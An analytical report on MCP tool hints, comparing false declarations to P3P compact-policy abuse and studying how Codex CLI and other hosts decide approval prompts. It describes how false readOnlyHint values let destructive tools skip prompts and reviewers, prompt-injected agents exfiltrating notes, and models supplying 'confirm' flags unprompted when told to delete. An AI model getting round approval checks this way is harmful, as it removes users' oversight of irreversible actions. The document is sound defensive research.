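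David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals defended the exceptions in the comments under Fried's post. Many developers had put delete links behind a login, where search engines couldn't follow them, and thought that justified breaking the rule. Convenience also mattered, because an ordinary link can only send GET, while POST needs a form or a script. The programmer Ian Bicking noted that forms and their buttons were awkward to fit into a page. Some of these developers knew the rule and judged that breaking it would do no harm, so they were not careless in the strict sense. Their judgment was largely correct until the accelerator arrived.

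Google had the better reading of the rule, which exists so that software can fetch pages freely. But it applied the rule to private pages, where few programs had relied on it before. Google could also change one program far more easily than thousands of developers could change their sites, and as Bicking pointed out, many of the old sites with unsafe links had no one maintaining them. A commenter found that even Google's Blogger service used a plain link to delete comments.

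37signals stopped the deletions by refusing the accelerator's requests, which carried a label identifying them as advance fetches. By October, Google had a new version that skipped any address with a question mark. Prodoehl (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quotes Google's explanation on a mailing list for WordPress developers. The change protected many older sites that used addresses like `index.php?action=delete&id=123`, but it didn't protect addresses like `/notes/12/delete`, which have no question mark. Bainbridge, in *Google Web Accelerator*, quotes another developer's warning that the new version had also stopped sending the label, so sites that relied on it could no longer refuse the requests.

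Mozilla's browsers took a safer approach. Bicking noted that they fetched pages in advance almost only where the site's author had marked a link for it. An author who adds such a mark has at least thought about advance fetching, unlike one who only made a link. `readOnlyHint` is also an explicit mark, but it loses this advantage when a framework sets it without the author's involvement.

The GET rule survived, and IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains the HTTP standard, proposes another safe method alongside GET. The rule likely survived in part because authors who break it mostly hurt their own service. Backpack's customers complained to 37signals, which had a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly.

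False hints may exist today without causing harm, as Backpack's links once did. A wrong `readOnlyHint: true` doesn't affect prompts in a host that asks the user about every call, or in one that never asks. If a popular host that asks about every call started to skip prompts for read-only tools, errors that had been harmless for months would all take effect at once.

### Internet Explorer and P3P

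The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that software could read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published it in 2002. A site could send a short version of its description, called a compact policy, along with a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and later returns to the site. A compact policy is a string of codes called tokens. For example, `TEL` means that the site may use the data for telemarketing, and `IND` means that it may keep the data indefinitely.

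*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) acknowledges that P3P had no technical way to make sites follow their policies, and it leaves enforcement to the law and self-regulation.

Internet Explorer used compact policies to decide which third-party cookies to accept. Third-party cookies come from a site other than the one the user is visiting, such as an advertising network, which can use them to track people across the web. By default, the browser rejected a third-party cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the sender declared in the policy that it collected personally identifiable information without offering the user a choice.

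A missing policy therefore counted against the site, much as a missing hint does under MCP's cautious defaults. Within a policy, however, an omission helped the site, because P3P policies list what a site does and a missing token meant that the site didn't do what that token described. Internet Explorer also ignored tokens it didn't recognise, as the first version of P3P required, and didn't check that the mandatory ones were present. A site could get its cookies accepted by sending one meaningless word, as Amazon did with `AMZN` and Facebook did in 2009 with `HONK`.

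### What the Carnegie Mellon researchers found

For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010. They took most of the addresses from the cache of a privacy-focused search engine and added popular sites, advertising networks and sites with a TRUSTe privacy seal. They checked the policies for undefined tokens, missing mandatory tokens and contradictions, such as a policy that declares telemarketing but no data that would include a phone number.

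Of the policies in the sample, 11,176 (34%) contained errors. Some companies repeated the same faulty policy across many sites, and the free web host Tripod alone accounted for 23% of the faulty policies. Counting each domain once lowers the error rate to 24%. Internet Explorer's default settings would have allowed cookies under 98% of the faulty policies and 99% of all policies in the sample.

Some errors were plainly accidental, such as writing `OPT` for `OTP` or using a token from an early draft of the standard. Other errors look more like attempts to get past the browser. The best evidence for this comes from P3P's requirement that every site with a compact policy also publish a full one. A full policy took more work, and Internet Explorer would accept a cookie without it.

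| Error in the compact policy | Policies | Share with a full policy |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 21,963 | 27% |
| Undefined tokens | 3,839 | 7% |
| Missing mandatory tokens | 6,402 | 7% |
| Decisions about individuals, but no identifying data | 1,059 | 40% |

The authors in the last row made a subtle mistake about what the tokens meant, but many had done the extra work of writing a full policy, which suggests that they were trying to comply. Those in the second and third rows had mostly done only what it took to get their cookies accepted. This difference hints at motive but can't settle it in any one case, since an author who had never heard of full policies would also have left one out.

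Many sites had copied their policies. Internet Explorer sometimes treated a company's own content as third-party when it appeared in a frame (a page embedded in another page). Microsoft's support site suggested fixing this with the policy `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks mandatory tokens. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, about a quarter of the faulty policies. Because it lists no category of data, it amounts to a claim that the site collects none.

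An even more popular policy came from a blog post on the website of the publisher O'Reilly, which said the policy "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times, but its tokens were all valid and consistent, so it isn't included in the 34%. The researchers checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no privacy policy on 15 of them, and the privacy policies on the other 15 didn't properly match the tokens. If all 4,360 copies were false, the share of faulty or false policies would rise to about 47%.

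### The 2012 dispute and the end of P3P

On 20 February 2012, Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing users' privacy settings. Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* quotes the compact policy that Google sent, which began "This is not a P3P policy!" and linked to an explanation. A person would have understood it, but few people see compact policies without special tools. Internet Explorer recognised none of the words, so it ignored them and accepted the cookie as if Google had declared no uses for it.

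Rachel Whetstone, Google's head of communications and policy, replied for the company in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*. She called P3P a "self-declaration" protocol and said sites couldn't practically comply with it while offering modern features, such as signing in to other sites with a Google account. She also pointed out that Microsoft's support site had recommended an invalid policy and that two of Microsoft's own sites, msn.com and live.com, had sent faulty ones.

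Cubrilovic (2012), in *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls*, found that Google wasn't alone. Facebook stated in its header that it had no P3P policy. It explained that the standard was out of date. Cubrilovic also found invalid P3P headers on almost 500 of the 10,000 most popular websites.

Whetstone was right that the loophole was old and that Microsoft had helped spread its use. The argument that compliance was impractical is weaker. Under P3P, sites were supposed to use the closest available terms and explain the rest in words, so Google could have sent something more honest, but Internet Explorer might then have blocked its cookies.

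Microsoft later added an option to reject any policy with undefined tokens. According to Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013), it was off by default in Internet Explorer 10 and 11. The option would have rejected Google's statement, but only about a third of the faulty policies in the 2010 sample had undefined tokens. Neither `CAO PSA OUR` nor O'Reilly's policy has any, so sites could have switched to either one. Leon and colleagues had warned that if browsers checked for errors, other errors that are harder to detect might become more common.

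P3P 1.1 had proposed a stricter test in 2006: browsers would reject a compact policy if the site had no full policy to go with it. This test would have excluded 79% of the policies in the 2010 sample. But the working group lacked support from implementers, and P3P 1.1 never became an official standard.

Legal enforcement didn't make up for this either. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that P3P policies were legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had taken no action over a false one. Customers sued Amazon over its compact policy, among other things. *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs* (2011), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court dismissed their claims because they hadn't alleged any harm. The case continued until the parties reached an undisclosed settlement in November 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *Amazon Settles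 Flash Cookie Lawsuit*.

By 2013, no other mainstream browser supported P3P. Microsoft then removed it from Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 10 and left it out of Edge. W3C retired the P3P 1.1 document in August 2018.

### The expedient author

A developer who pasted in `CAO PSA OUR` to make a login work was rarely hostile and not necessarily careless. One answer to *does p3p allows parent frame to read my cookies*, a question on the programming site Stack Overflow, recommends that policy to make sure an application works as expected. The developer who wrote the answer admits being unsure how legally binding such policies are, and advises others to change the policy afterwards to describe the information they actually use. That step is easy to skip because the application already works.

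An honest P3P policy could break a feature immediately, and a false one had no consequences unless somebody checked it. Ordinary developers have a reason to make a false declaration when it removes a restriction. Tool authors face a similar temptation if a host skips confirmation prompts because of a hint, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI does. An expedient author knowingly gives a false hint, like a shop that marks `finalizeCart` as read-only to avoid a prompt.

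Expedient authors fit neither the careless nor the hostile category. Better documentation, which helps careless authors, does little for expedient ones because they already know their declarations are false. Unlike hostile authors, they have no interest in the harm itself and will usually be honest if honesty is easy enough or lying is risky enough. Microsoft could probably have prevented many copies of `CAO PSA OUR` by fixing how its browser treated frames.

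Expedient authors also err in only one direction, because they have no reason to make a safe tool look dangerous. A careless author may forget a reassuring hint or add one by mistake. Expedient authors make false declarations in response to a restriction, so a survey done before hosts rely on hints will undercount these declarations. Hostile authors respond to new rules this way too, but P3P suggests that expedient authors can be far more numerous, since they include major companies and thousands of developers who copy a solution from a help page.

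### How far the comparison with tool hints holds

Tool hints share the main weaknesses of both web declarations. Software acts on them automatically, their protocols don't check them against actual behaviour, and users seldom see them. Copying can spread one author's mistake or shortcut to thousands of others.

MCP's design is better than P3P's in one respect. Its cautious defaults apply to each field separately, so nonsense values or an empty set of hints do not make a tool look safer to a host that follows them. To avoid a prompt, a deletion tool's author has to send the false hint `readOnlyHint: true`. Google could say it had openly stated in its header that the header was not a policy, but a tool author would have no such excuse if an app directory reviewer compared the hint with what the tool does.

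Tool authors also have less to lose by being honest. When Internet Explorer blocked a cookie, the feature that needed it could stop working, and the user might never learn why. A host can ask the user to approve the call instead. Users can also judge a request to delete "tax records 2025" more easily than a cookie from an advertising company they've never heard of. Tool authors should therefore be less tempted to lie, at least while someone is there to answer the prompt. If an agent runs overnight and a prompt stops it until morning, an honest hint can break the product much as an honest P3P policy did.

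A false hint can do more damage than a tracking cookie, since a tool call can delete files or spend money. But serious damage is easier to notice. Backpack's customers saw within days that their pages were gone, while sites sent false P3P policies for years without most users knowing. A false hint on a tool that deletes notes would probably be noticed fairly quickly, but a search tool that declares `openWorldHint: false` while sending every query to an outside company could go unnoticed for much longer.

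## Codex CLI and other hosts that skip prompts because of a hint

OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses a tool's hints to decide whether to ask the user before calling it. Yao and colleagues classify only Codex CLI this way among 41 open-source hosts, though the code editor VS Code also skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. If an author marks a deletion tool read-only, by mistake or on purpose, either host can run it without asking the user.

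### The default rule

As Yao and colleagues describe the default, Codex CLI prompts unless a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or not destructive and closed to outside systems. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that a tool with a destructive hint needs approval even if it also has a read-only hint. Together, these amount to four steps:

1. If `destructiveHint` is true, ask the user.
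2. Otherwise, if `readOnlyHint` is true, run the tool.
3. Otherwise, if `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` are both explicitly false, run the tool.
4. Otherwise, ask the user.

Step 1 departs from the MCP schema, under which `destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool. Codex CLI prompts the user when a tool is marked both read-only and destructive. This helps when a careless author copies the hints from a read-only tool, changes `destructiveHint` to true and forgets to change `readOnlyHint`. A hostile author can avoid setting both hints to true.

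Step 3 lets some tools that make changes run without a prompt. An `add_note` tool that deletes nothing and contacts no outside system qualifies if its author declares both facts.

Step 2 ignores `openWorldHint`, so a web search tool correctly marked read-only and open-world runs without a prompt and sends its search terms to an outside service. Suppose planted text makes the agent read a private note with one read-only tool and paste it into a web search with another. Codex CLI runs both calls without a prompt, even though both authors filled in their hints correctly. The March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog warns that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, which a rule that checks one tool at a time can't take into account.

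The rule was looser in early 2026. Prompts based on hints at first covered only apps, OpenAI's term for connectors to outside services. In February, *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers* extended them to servers that users add themselves. Later that month, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* introduced step 1. The code before and after the second change gives these results, compared with the rule that Yao and colleagues describe:

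| Hints on the tool | Before the second change | After it | Yao and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Run | Run | Ask |
| Only `destructiveHint: true` | Run | Ask | Ask |
| `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true` | Run | Ask | Ask |
| Only `readOnlyHint: false` | Run | Run | Ask |

Before the second change, users got no prompt for a tool marked as destructive unless its author had also explicitly set `readOnlyHint: false`. Neither February version prompted users about tools without hints. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, still described the default mode this way in July, but the version in Yao and colleagues' November 2026 paper prompts users about tools without hints.

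### Four authors of one deletion tool

Suppose four authors each publish a `delete_note` tool with the same code:

| Author | Hints | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: true` | 1 | Prompt |
| Careless, leaves the hints out | None | 4 | Prompt |
| Careless, copies the hints from `list_notes` | `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false` | 2 | No prompt |
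| Hostile | `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false` | 2 | No prompt |

Yao and colleagues tested their own `delete_note` tool in Codex CLI. When a user was present, an approval dialog appeared before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. When they ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused the call because nobody could approve it.

That refusal is safe, but an expedient author whose customers run agents overnight then has a reason to mark the tool read-only. Doing so produces the same hints as the last two rows of the table.

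A host that relies only on hints has to treat a careless author who copied them the same as a malicious one. It needs other information to treat them differently.

A host could help protect users from a careless author's wrong hints by prompting before it runs any tool with "delete" in its name, whatever the hints say. A careless author has no reason to disguise the name, so the user would get a prompt. A hostile author could avoid the prompt by calling the same tool `tidy_notes`.

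Even among honest authors, such a check would miss many tools. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looks for destructive tools using names, descriptions and a few signs in the code. In 40 repositories they fully audited, it extracted 188 destructive tools but flagged only 54 as destructive. A name check could prevent some accidents, but to guard against a hostile author, the host needs information about the server that doesn't come from its author, such as which organisation runs it.

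Even a careful author's hint may protect the user only once. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes an option to approve a tool for the rest of the session. Codex CLI stores that approval by server, connector and tool name, but not by arguments. If a user chooses this option when approving the deletion of "old draft", they will get no prompt if planted text makes the agent delete "tax records 2025" later in the session.

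### Other protections that rely on the same hints

Codex CLI users can have a second agent review approval requests for them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this reviewer should block, including sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. But OpenAI explains that the reviewer evaluates only calls that already need approval, so if `delete_note` has a false read-only hint, neither the user nor the reviewer sees the call.

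A stricter setting for apps has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists `destructive_enabled`, which a user can turn off to block app tools marked destructive. Vaughan points out that a write tool marked read-only still runs. If all four authors published their tools as apps, turning it off would block the careful author's tool, while the two tools with false hints would still run without a prompt. An author who loses customers this way has another reason to change the hint.

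Vaughan nevertheless argues that a properly configured sandbox and reviewer would stop a malicious server from getting past Codex CLI's defences with false hints. This seems too optimistic, because the call never reaches the reviewer and the sandbox restricts the commands that Codex CLI runs on the user's computer. The sandbox doesn't cover a remote notes server that deletes notes from its own database.

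### Other hosts and GitHub's read-only mode

In July 2026, OpenAI added an optional mode called `writes` to Codex CLI's settings for app tools. As Vaughan describes it, a tool runs without a prompt only if it has `readOnlyHint: true` and no destructive hint. Non-destructive, closed-world tools such as `add_note` no longer run without approval in this mode. The mode also removes the option to remember an approval, so a user who approves a call for "old draft" gets a new prompt for "tax records 2025".

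The `writes` mode protects users when an author honestly declares that a tool makes changes but wrongly believes that it can't destroy anything. For example, an author might mark `save_note` as non-destructive and closed-world, forgetting that it overwrites any note with the same title. The default rule would run that tool without a prompt, but `writes` mode prompts the user first. Neither mode prompts the user about a deletion tool with a false read-only hint.

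VS Code also prompts before ordinary MCP calls but skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, according to Yao and colleagues. All four `delete_note` tools would therefore get the same results there as in Codex CLI.

ChatGPT also requires approval for some tools. According to a May 2026 changelog entry from OpenAI (2026), when a tool needs approval, ChatGPT now waits until the user approves before it gives the tool's input to the app's widget, the small interface that the app displays in a conversation. Previously, the widget received the input at the start, but an approval prompt can't keep private text from an app whose widget already has it. The entry doesn't specify whether hints determine which tools need approval.

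Vaughan reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that uses a second model to assess the risk of a call rather than relying only on hints. Such a classifier could in principle detect that a tool called `delete_note` shouldn't be marked read-only. It would have more trouble with `tidy_notes`, since a hostile author writes the name and description as well as the hints.

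GitHub's read-only mode uses the hint to select which tools the agent gets. If a GitHub developer forgets the hint on a search tool, the tool disappears from this mode, and users are likely to notice and report it. If a developer wrongly marks a write tool as read-only, the tool stays available, and nothing looks wrong until the agent changes something. Users who chose this mode also have less reason to watch for changes.

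In March 2026, the post on the Model Context Protocol blog said that no host let users filter tools by their hints, and described GitHub's mode as the closest working example. In April, OpenAI's reference listed the settings for blocking destructive and open-world app tools. These settings remove tools that are marked as risky, while GitHub's mode removes tools that are not marked as safe. GitHub's approach is safer if an author forgets a hint, because the tool becomes unavailable.

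### What a per-server setting changes

A host can't learn an author's motives from the hints, but the user may know who runs the server. The Model Context Protocol blog post suggests that policy can rely on hints from a company's own server, but that hints from an unknown server are "informational at best".

Codex CLI has offered a way to do this for custom servers since April 2026. Zeng (2026), in *Add server-level approval defaults for custom MCP servers*, lets users choose an approval mode for each server. A user who trusts a company's notes server more than a stranger's could add these lines to the two servers' settings:

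```toml
[mcp_servers.company_notes]
default_tools_approval_mode = "auto"

[mcp_servers.unknown_notes]
default_tools_approval_mode = "prompt"
```

With `auto`, Codex CLI applies the hint rule to the company's tools. With `prompt`, it requires approval for every call to the stranger's server, so a false read-only hint doesn't help the stranger. The stranger's harmless `list_notes` tool also needs approval, even if its hints are correct.

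The setting helps only if the user changes it, because Codex CLI falls back to `auto` when neither the server nor the tool has its own mode. A newly installed server therefore gets the same treatment as one that the user's employer has run for years. `prompt` would be a safer default for new servers, though users might respond to the extra prompts by switching everything to `auto`.

Hints from an unknown server also do little to inform users at present. According to the March blog post, no host showed hints in its approval prompts. If a prompt for `delete_note` included the words "declared read-only", a user might spot the contradiction and refuse. But the same words in a prompt for a hostile tool called `tidy_notes` could reassure the user. A host could avoid this by showing an unknown server's hints only when they warn of risk.

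### Whether installing a server is enough

Some people would object that users have already decided to trust a server when they install it. On this view, a user who suspects the author of lying about `readOnlyHint` shouldn't have installed the server, and extra prompts only make an honest server more annoying to use.

The objection is strong for a local server, which can do harm without any tool call. It is weaker for a remote server, because a user who installs one may be willing to let the agent send it a shopping list but not a tax return.

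The objection also conflates trust in an author's motives with trust in the author's accuracy. A contract or a long public record can be good evidence that an author means well, but neither shows that the author set the hints correctly on every tool, some of which may have been added after the user installed the server.

Vaughan's checklist for helping authors set their hints correctly marks a tool called `send_webhook` as idempotent, with a comment that sending the same webhook twice is safe. A webhook is an automatic message from one service to another, often about an event such as a new order. Whether it is safe to repeat depends on the receiving service. If that service ships a parcel for every message, a host that relies on the hint and retries after a lost reply could cause a second shipment. Vaughan is an expert with no apparent motive to mislead anyone, so trusting Vaughan's intentions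 wouldn't prevent this mistake.

A company can check its own servers' hints. For example, it can run every tool marked read-only through a test account that has no permission to make changes. If a tool fails because it tried to save something, its hint is wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove the hint is right, since an unusual request might still cause a change, but it is better evidence than knowing that a colleague wrote the tool.

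Users who can't run such tests can set a mode for an individual tool, which in Zeng's design takes priority over the server's mode. They can leave a colleague's server on `auto` and set only `delete_note` to `prompt`, so that tool still triggers a prompt if it is wrongly marked read-only. But they have to know which tools need this. The name `delete_note` makes the need obvious, but a user is unlikely to single out a `sync_notes` tool that deletes old copies, especially if its author has marked it read-only.

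## What trusting hints would change across 41 hosts

Most popular open-source hosts run destructive tools without asking the user. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every host asked before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share of the tool-application pairs they studied in which destructive calls run unapproved would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, assuming that servers are honest. Hostile authors could cause most of the harm from believing hints even if they were behind fewer than one harmful call in a hundred, although several numbers in that calculation are guesses.

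### How the study paired tools with hosts

Yao and colleagues began with the 29,242 GitHub repositories in MCP's registry. They kept the 17,554 public ones written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript that were neither archived nor copies of other projects. Their sample of 1,000 combined the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers set aside 100 that they had used to develop the program and drew 366 of the others for closer reading.

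Two language models from different families read the code of each tool without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. They also recorded whether the server itself asked for confirmation.

Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about the server's confirmation step for 58 of the 60, and about whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Removing such actions would cut the number of destructive tools by about 12%. To test the models on cases with known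 answers, Yao and colleagues also edited the code of 20 real tools and wrote 30 artificial servers. The models classified the confirmation step correctly in every case.

The 41 hosts are 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs) for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent from another company traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. Yao and colleagues also ran seven hosts against a test server, and only one detail differed from their reading of the code.

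### Who asks the user now

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). That includes the 20% or so whose authors added a destructive hint and left confirmation to the host. Another 8.9% have a confirmation step that the model can complete by itself, for example by calling the tool again with `confirm` set to true. When planted text told models to delete a note on such a server, they often supplied the confirmation even though the text hadn't mentioned it.

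Fewer than 1% of destructive tools ask a person to confirm. Yao and colleagues found 168 that ask by default through elicitation, MCP's mechanism for questions from the server, but 130 of them still run if the host doesn't support it.

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step, including all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications. Seven hosts prompt the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses the hints to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code leaves that decision to a language model. On the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, a destructive hint has no effect on whether the user gets a prompt. In tests on four of the SDKs, a destructive hint alone stopped none of the 180 injected deletions that the models attempted.

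Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether a person would have to approve the call. They weighted each tool by how many tools in the registry it represents. No approval step applies in 60.7% of the pairs with applications and 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts.

The 60.7% figure depends heavily on which applications Yao and colleagues chose. Because servers so rarely request approval, it is close to the share of applications without an approval step, 64%. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if the seven added no unapproved pairs. Each application also counts equally, however many people use it, so 60.7% is not the share of real destructive calls that run unapproved.

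### If every host believed the hints

Yao and colleagues next asked what would happen if every host prompted for every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They compared this with two changes that don't rely on hints. The table covers the 25 applications, and the last column counts tools that their program had flagged but the models judged harmless:

| Rule | Destructive pairs with no approval | Harmless pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
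|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless hints mark the tool safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run unless a person confirms through the server | 0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions helps little because so few servers send any. The last rule would make 71.0% of destructive pairs end in a refusal because most hosts can't relay the question, so it is less ideal than it looks in the table. Some of those refusals would come after the user had approved the call in the host, because the server can't detect that approval.

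Under the hint rule, the remaining 5.4% consists of tools whose authors set `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`, so the host doesn't ask for confirmation, and whose servers don't ask either. The figure is the same for applications and for all 41 hosts because the host's old default no longer matters. It rises to at least 10.6% across all hosts when Yao and colleagues add the destructive tools their program failed to flag. This is a minimum because they assumed that tools the program never found had no hints.

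Some of these reassurances are accurate. A `send_message` tool deletes nothing, so `destructiveHint: false` is arguably correct for it, but Yao and colleagues count it as destructive because nobody can unsend the message. Their models also counted some actions as destructive that people considered harmless. Part of the 5.4% may therefore come from honest authors who filled in the field correctly. A host that skipped the prompt only for tools marked read-only would ask about tools like `send_message`, as well as deletion tools wrongly marked non-destructive, but it would also ask about more harmless tools.

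The rise from 32.5% to 82.6% comes mainly from missing hints and partly from overcautious ones. The increase may be smaller in everyday use, because the count covers only harmless tools that the program flagged as suspicious. The program flagged any tool with a destructive hint unless it was also marked read-only, so overcautious hints are overrepresented. It seldom flagged tools with names like `list_notes`, which authors may be more likely to mark read-only.

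Nearly all of the fall to 5.4% comes from asking the user about tools that lack hints. A host that asked about every call would bring the unapproved share to zero. Believing hints instead lets 5.4% of destructive pairs run without approval, and saves the user only about one prompt in six for the harmless tools in the count. On these figures, believing hints looks like a poor trade, at least until more authors supply them.

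### Adding hostile authors

The 5.4% says nothing about hostile authors, who would mark every harmful tool as safe. The following calculation is only illustrative, but it gives a sense of how rare they would have to be for a host to disregard them. It compares a host that always prompts with one that skips the prompt when hints mark a tool safe, and considers only calls that would harm the user if they ran. The average extra harm per call from believing hints is

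extra harm = qc(1 − m)eh + qm · m · H

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | Share of these calls that go to hostile authors' tools | Varies | Unknown |
| e | Share of honest authors' tools with a false reassurance | 0.054 | Yao and colleagues' 5.4% |
| h | Harm from a call to an honest author's tool | 1 | Unit of measurement |
| H | Harm from a call to a hostile author's tool | 100 | Guess |
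| qc | Chance that a prompt would have stopped the call, honest author | 0.5 | Guess |
| qm | The same chance, hostile author | 0.1 | Guess |

The first term covers careless authors. Trusting hints changes the outcome only if the tool has a falsely reassuring hint and the user would have refused the call. The second term covers hostile authors and has no *e* because it assumes they always set the false hint. Users are less likely to refuse their calls because hostile authors try to make the calls look ordinary. Users of postmark-mcp, for example, would have seen nothing wrong in the prompt.

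| Hostile share of harmful calls | Careless term | Hostile term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.27% | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.1 |

Hostile and careless authors cause equal amounts of the extra harm when hostile authors are behind about 0.27% of harmful calls, or one in 370. At 1%, hostile authors cause nearly four times as much of it as careless authors do. Most of the extra harm would then remain even if better documentation eliminated careless authors' errors.

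These results depend heavily on *H*. If a hostile author's call does ten times as much harm as an honest author's, instead of a hundred times, the terms are equal at a hostile share of about 2.6%. Nobody has measured this ratio. A hostile author can target the most valuable data, but an accident that erases a company's database may be just as bad as a theft.

The share of hostile servers is also unknown. Security scanners can't provide it, since most of the alerts that Chen and colleagues checked were wrong. Even confirmed cases are hard to count. *MalSkills* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills (a type of add-on), recovered 597 malicious uploads from one marketplace, but only 100 were distinct. Which of those numbers matters depends on how many people installed each copy.

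Even a count of hostile servers wouldn't be enough to work out *m*, because *m* is a share of harmful calls. Suppose one server in 1,000 is hostile and all servers get equal use. If one destructive call in 100 on honest servers is unwanted, but every call to a hostile server does harm, hostile authors are behind about 9% of harmful calls. But a hostile server may have very few users before somebody discovers it, which would make the share much smaller. The true value of *m* could be above or below 0.27%.

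The share of harmful calls that come from hostile tools may also rise as models improve, because models would misuse honest tools less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded against the company's latest models in only 0.09% of test attempts, even with no approval step.

The honest error rate is better supported than the other inputs, but still uncertain. The estimate is too high if many of the reassurances are accurate and too low if the program missed many inaccurate ones. The actual rate could also rise once hosts start skipping prompts, because expedient authors would then have a reason to mark their tools safe.

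### How often users stop a bad call

The calculation assumes that users refuse half of the harmful calls from honest authors' tools. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a much smaller share. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

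Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirmation prompts but wants more independent evidence that the replacement is safe.

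Anthropic's better-known figure is that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were safe. OpenAI's figures suggest that nearly all are safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 720 would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer rejected only seven of the 720. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

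People refused much more often in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Twenty-two stopped the agent from permanently deleting an old timesheet, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport.

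The studies that found 13.6% and 59.6% tested people under very different conditions. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, often after dozens of others. A guess of 0.5 for *qc* therefore seems reasonable for a short session with clear prompts, but much too high for a developer who has been approving prompts all afternoon.

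Surveys suggest that many developers are in the second position. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 64% of 203 developers often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% did so. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet, external APIs and connected tools without close review, and this category includes most MCP calls. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way.

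Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, about a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably worse. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Users evidently take much the same shortcut as a host that trusts `readOnlyHint`, so they may give a tool that looks read-only little scrutiny even when a permission prompt appears.

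Other users have removed the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let the agent run any command that begins with `python`, and such a command can do almost anything.

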